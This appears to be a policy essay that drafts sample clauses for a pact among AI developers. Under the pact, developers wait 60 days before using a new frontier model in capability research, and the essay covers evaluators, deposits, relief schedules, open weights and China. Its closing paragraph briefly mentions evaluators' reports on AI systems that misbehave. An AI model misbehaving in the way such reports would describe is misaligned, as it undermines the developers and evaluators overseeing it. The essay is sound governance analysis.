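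Amodei has said that a lead of more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese models is rare. In the worst case, a 60-day wait would use up a six-month lead in about a year and a 12-month lead in about two. If each new model sped up research by a quarter, the six-month lead would last about five years. Even in the worst case, a 14-day wait would take more than four years to use up a six-month lead and almost nine years to use up a 12-month lead. These figures assume that Chinese developers keep their current pace and that American developers do not otherwise pull ahead.

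An American developer that stays out is a more immediate problem. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a signatory leads that developer by three months and has to wait 60 days for each model, the second wait could wipe out its lead within a year. With 14-day waits, that would take seven models. Drafters should therefore worry first about which American developers sign.

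### Who must join, and what they owe

The sample pact below makes the 60-day wait a duty that companies owe each other. Its numbers are only examples. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US foreign-investment committee has to make its agreements effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A drafter can check each clause against that standard.

Suppose five American developers own 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the computing power used to train frontier models.

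> The duties begin once developers with 80 percent of frontier training capacity have signed and a law or official clearance permits the wait.

The pact needs both of the two largest developers. If one of them stayed out, the others would have only 70 or 75 percent, depending on which one it was, and that is below the threshold. Any one of the other three can stay out, so none of them has a veto. Counting signatures instead would work poorly because the count would include companies like Nvidia, which signed the Accord but mainly sells chips. The pact includes the condition about the law because an agreement to wait may count as a limit on output under competition law.

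> For 60 days after training a frontier model, a signatory does not use it in research meant to make later models more capable.

The pact has to define a frontier model. It could define one as any model that does at least as well on the evaluators' tests as the best model of six months earlier. This definition covers the leader and its close rivals, while letting developers further behind catch up without waiting. The tests should measure skill at AI research, since a model can do well on school exams without being much use in building its successor.

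> Each signatory registers its exempt safety projects before training ends. Embedded evaluators may inspect the projects and all records of the model's use.

Inspection has to happen inside the company. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the verification problem with arms control. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance, and later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators with access to the company's records can at least see which teams ran the new model and when.

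> Each signatory pays a deposit. If it breaks the wait, the deposit goes to a public fund, and the other signatories remain bound.

The money should not go to rivals, who would then profit from accusing one another.

### A trigger that evaluators can test

Evaluators have no access to a non-signatory's premises, so the escape clause has to rely on something they can observe from outside. A released model is the best candidate because evaluators can test it and a second team can reproduce the result.

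Evaluators can use the tests to measure how far behind the outsider is. Suppose it releases a model in October that scores 70, and a signatory's model first scored 70 in May. The outsider is then five months behind. Evaluators should also count signatories' unreleased models. Otherwise, a signatory could hold a model back to make the gap look smaller and shorten its own wait.

| How far the closest outsider lags behind | Signatories' wait |
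|---|---|
| More than six months | 60 days |
| Three to six months | 30 days |
| Less than three months | 14 days |

> Relief lasts six months. The 60-day wait then returns unless the evaluators again find an outsider within six months of the frontier.

This method probably overstates the lead, because the outsider may have a better model that it has not released. Signatories would complain about that with some justification, but the alternative is to act on rumours about a rival's unreleased models.

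If the American developer with 10 percent stays out and is two months behind, the pact can start without it, but the wait is 14 days from the beginning. Signatories that want the full 60 days could raise the threshold above 90 percent, but this would give each of the five developers a veto. The lower threshold seems preferable because a short wait is better than risking no wait at all if one company refuses to join, and the evaluators begin work either way.

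> The wait never falls below 14 days, whatever non-signatories do. Signatories keep their evaluators, their protection against theft and their ability to shut a model down.

Anthropic already waits 14 days without any pact, so this floor requires no more of the other signatories than Anthropic already does. The remaining items guard against risks that add up across companies.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

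An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. A signatory that published a new model this way on the first day would defeat the purpose of the wait, because every outsider could immediately use the model to build a better one.

> A signatory does not publish a frontier model's weights until the waiting period has ended and the model has passed the safety tests with its safeguards removed.

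The last condition is included because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The Paris signatories acknowledged both this risk and the value of open models for research, but they set no rule. The sample clause still allows a developer to publish a model, but the developer must assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

A signatory could also get around the wait by downloading an outsider's open model that is as good as its own new one. The wait should therefore apply to any frontier model, whoever made it. For an outsider's model, the 60 days should run from publication.

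A Canadian, European or Chinese developer can join on the same terms if its country lets the evaluators in. The entry threshold should not depend on a Chinese developer joining, because a developer whose government forbade it to sign would then have a veto over the American companies. Chinese developers' released models still count in the schedule for relief, so the pact accounts for their progress without needing their consent. Limits on their conduct have to come from talks between governments.

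### Testing the draft against a cheat, a newcomer and a false accusation

Suppose a signatory secretly defects by registering capability research as safety work, then uses its new model after ten days, before the required wait is over. If evaluators inspect one in five safety projects at random and the company has spread the forbidden work over six, the chance that all six escape inspection is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26 percent. The company therefore has a 74 percent chance of being caught. If skipping the wait is worth $300 million, and the company keeps that gain even when caught, a deposit of about $407 million, forfeited on detection, makes cheating unprofitable on average.

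A more careful cheater would hide the work in a single project. The chance of discovery would then fall to 20 percent, and the deposit would have to exceed $1.5 billion. If evaluators inspect half the projects, $600 million is enough. More inspectors can therefore replace some of the deposit, which helps small developers with little cash. Inspectors cannot check a data centre that the company has concealed, so the pact relies on employees to report it. The governments that signed in Paris promised those employees confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

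Suppose a sixth developer enters the market after the other five have all signed, and trains a model two months behind the frontier. The newcomer cannot end the pact by reducing the signatories' share, because the 80 percent threshold applies only at the start. But it does cut the signatories' wait to 14 days, so by staying out it gains at most 14 days on each model instead of up to 60.

The newcomer still does slightly better outside the pact. The pact alone cannot change that, but it can at least avoid making joining less attractive. Unlike a late joiner to the tobacco settlement, a new signatory should owe nothing for past years, wait only on models it finishes after signing, and pay fees in proportion to its computing power.

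A signatory might falsely accuse another of breaking the wait. Even a real breach would not release the accuser from the wait or entitle it to any of the deposit. The evaluators check the records and publish a finding within 30 days. A leak to the press could still embarrass the accused company before then, so the pact should require signatories to take complaints to the evaluators first.

A mistake about an outsider is more dangerous, since it shortens everyone's wait. Suppose a team of evaluators has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding that an outsider has caught up. If two teams must agree and their errors are independent, the chance drops to 1 percent. Teams that use the same test questions will often make the same error, so each should write its own. If both teams are still wrong, the 14-day minimum wait applies, so the worst result is six months of 14-day waits.

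### Why a law would do more than a pact

If Congress imposed the 60-day wait, no American developer could gain by refusing to sign, and the order among them would change little because all would wait. The pact would need neither the entry threshold nor relief for American outsiders. Under Amodei's version, states could also set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability alone is not enough.

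The case for voluntary agreements rests partly on flexibility. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and choose auditors without government licences. It also suggests that the FTC could punish a signatory that broke its public promises, although it doubts how long an opt-in arrangement can last. A breach would be easier to prove if the promise were specific, such as "We will wait 60 days" rather than "each company should implement robust controls". The FTC could not use this theory against a non-signatory, which has made no such promise.

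Companies can sign a pact while Congress is still debating a law, but the pact can make a law less likely. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, described the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new rules, even though the Accord's text says "it may make sense to codify" the four layers later. A drafter can reduce this risk with a clause under which the pact is replaced by a law once one is passed.

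> No signatory may cite this pact as a reason to oppose legislation. The pact's waiting period ends when a law imposes a waiting period at least as long on every frontier developer in the country.

Signatories might refuse to accept the first sentence, and people should know that before they praise the pact. The floor should stay in force even when the second sentence applies, because a law on waiting periods may not cover theft or embedded evaluators.

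### Would it protect the largest companies?

Smaller developers have reason to be suspicious. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that they were unhappy after the government discussed frontier rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who opposed the antitrust waiver, complained that the companies setting the speed limit would all come from one country. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

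A waiting period gives challengers time to catch up, so it is an odd way to protect a market leader. In the sample pact, a developer more than six months behind does not have to wait at all. The objection that the pact protects leaders is stronger once a challenger reaches the frontier. The challenger must then wait like everyone else, just when it might have overtaken the leaders, and admit evaluators whose cost is a heavier burden on a small company. Fees that rise with company size and published admission rules would partly address this, and the published rules would also help against an antitrust challenge. Nobody from a signatory should choose the evaluators or write their tests.

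In June Scientific American reported that some researchers saw Anthropic's warnings as business strategy, and quoted a sceptic who predicted that Elon Musk "would never slow down". By September Musk was among the leaders who said development needed to slow. That is only a statement, but a pact with evaluators could show whether he meant it.

### Would it cede ground to China?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common fear that a US slowdown would hand the lead to China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. They learn from the answers of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. The paper estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely.

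On these estimates, limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink it at all, because Chinese developers would also get them later. The 60-day wait is the first kind of limit, since it restricts research but not release dates. Under the sample pact, a signatory could release a model during the wait, and a Chinese developer could use it to improve its own systems before the signatory was allowed to do the same. A drafter worried about China could prevent this by delaying general release until the wait ends, but signatories would lose sales.

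The estimates are uncertain, and a country that fears losing the lead may not want to rely on them. The schedule of relief limits the damage if they are wrong. Once a Chinese model comes within three months of the frontier, the wait drops to 14 days and delays progress by at most 42 days a year. Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would lengthen the lead that the wait shortens.

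Chip controls may not make China more willing to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If the model is right, signatories could do more to persuade Chinese developers to slow down by sharing what their evaluators find when an AI system misbehaves. The reports could describe the failure but omit the methods that made the system capable, so that they don't help a rival catch up.
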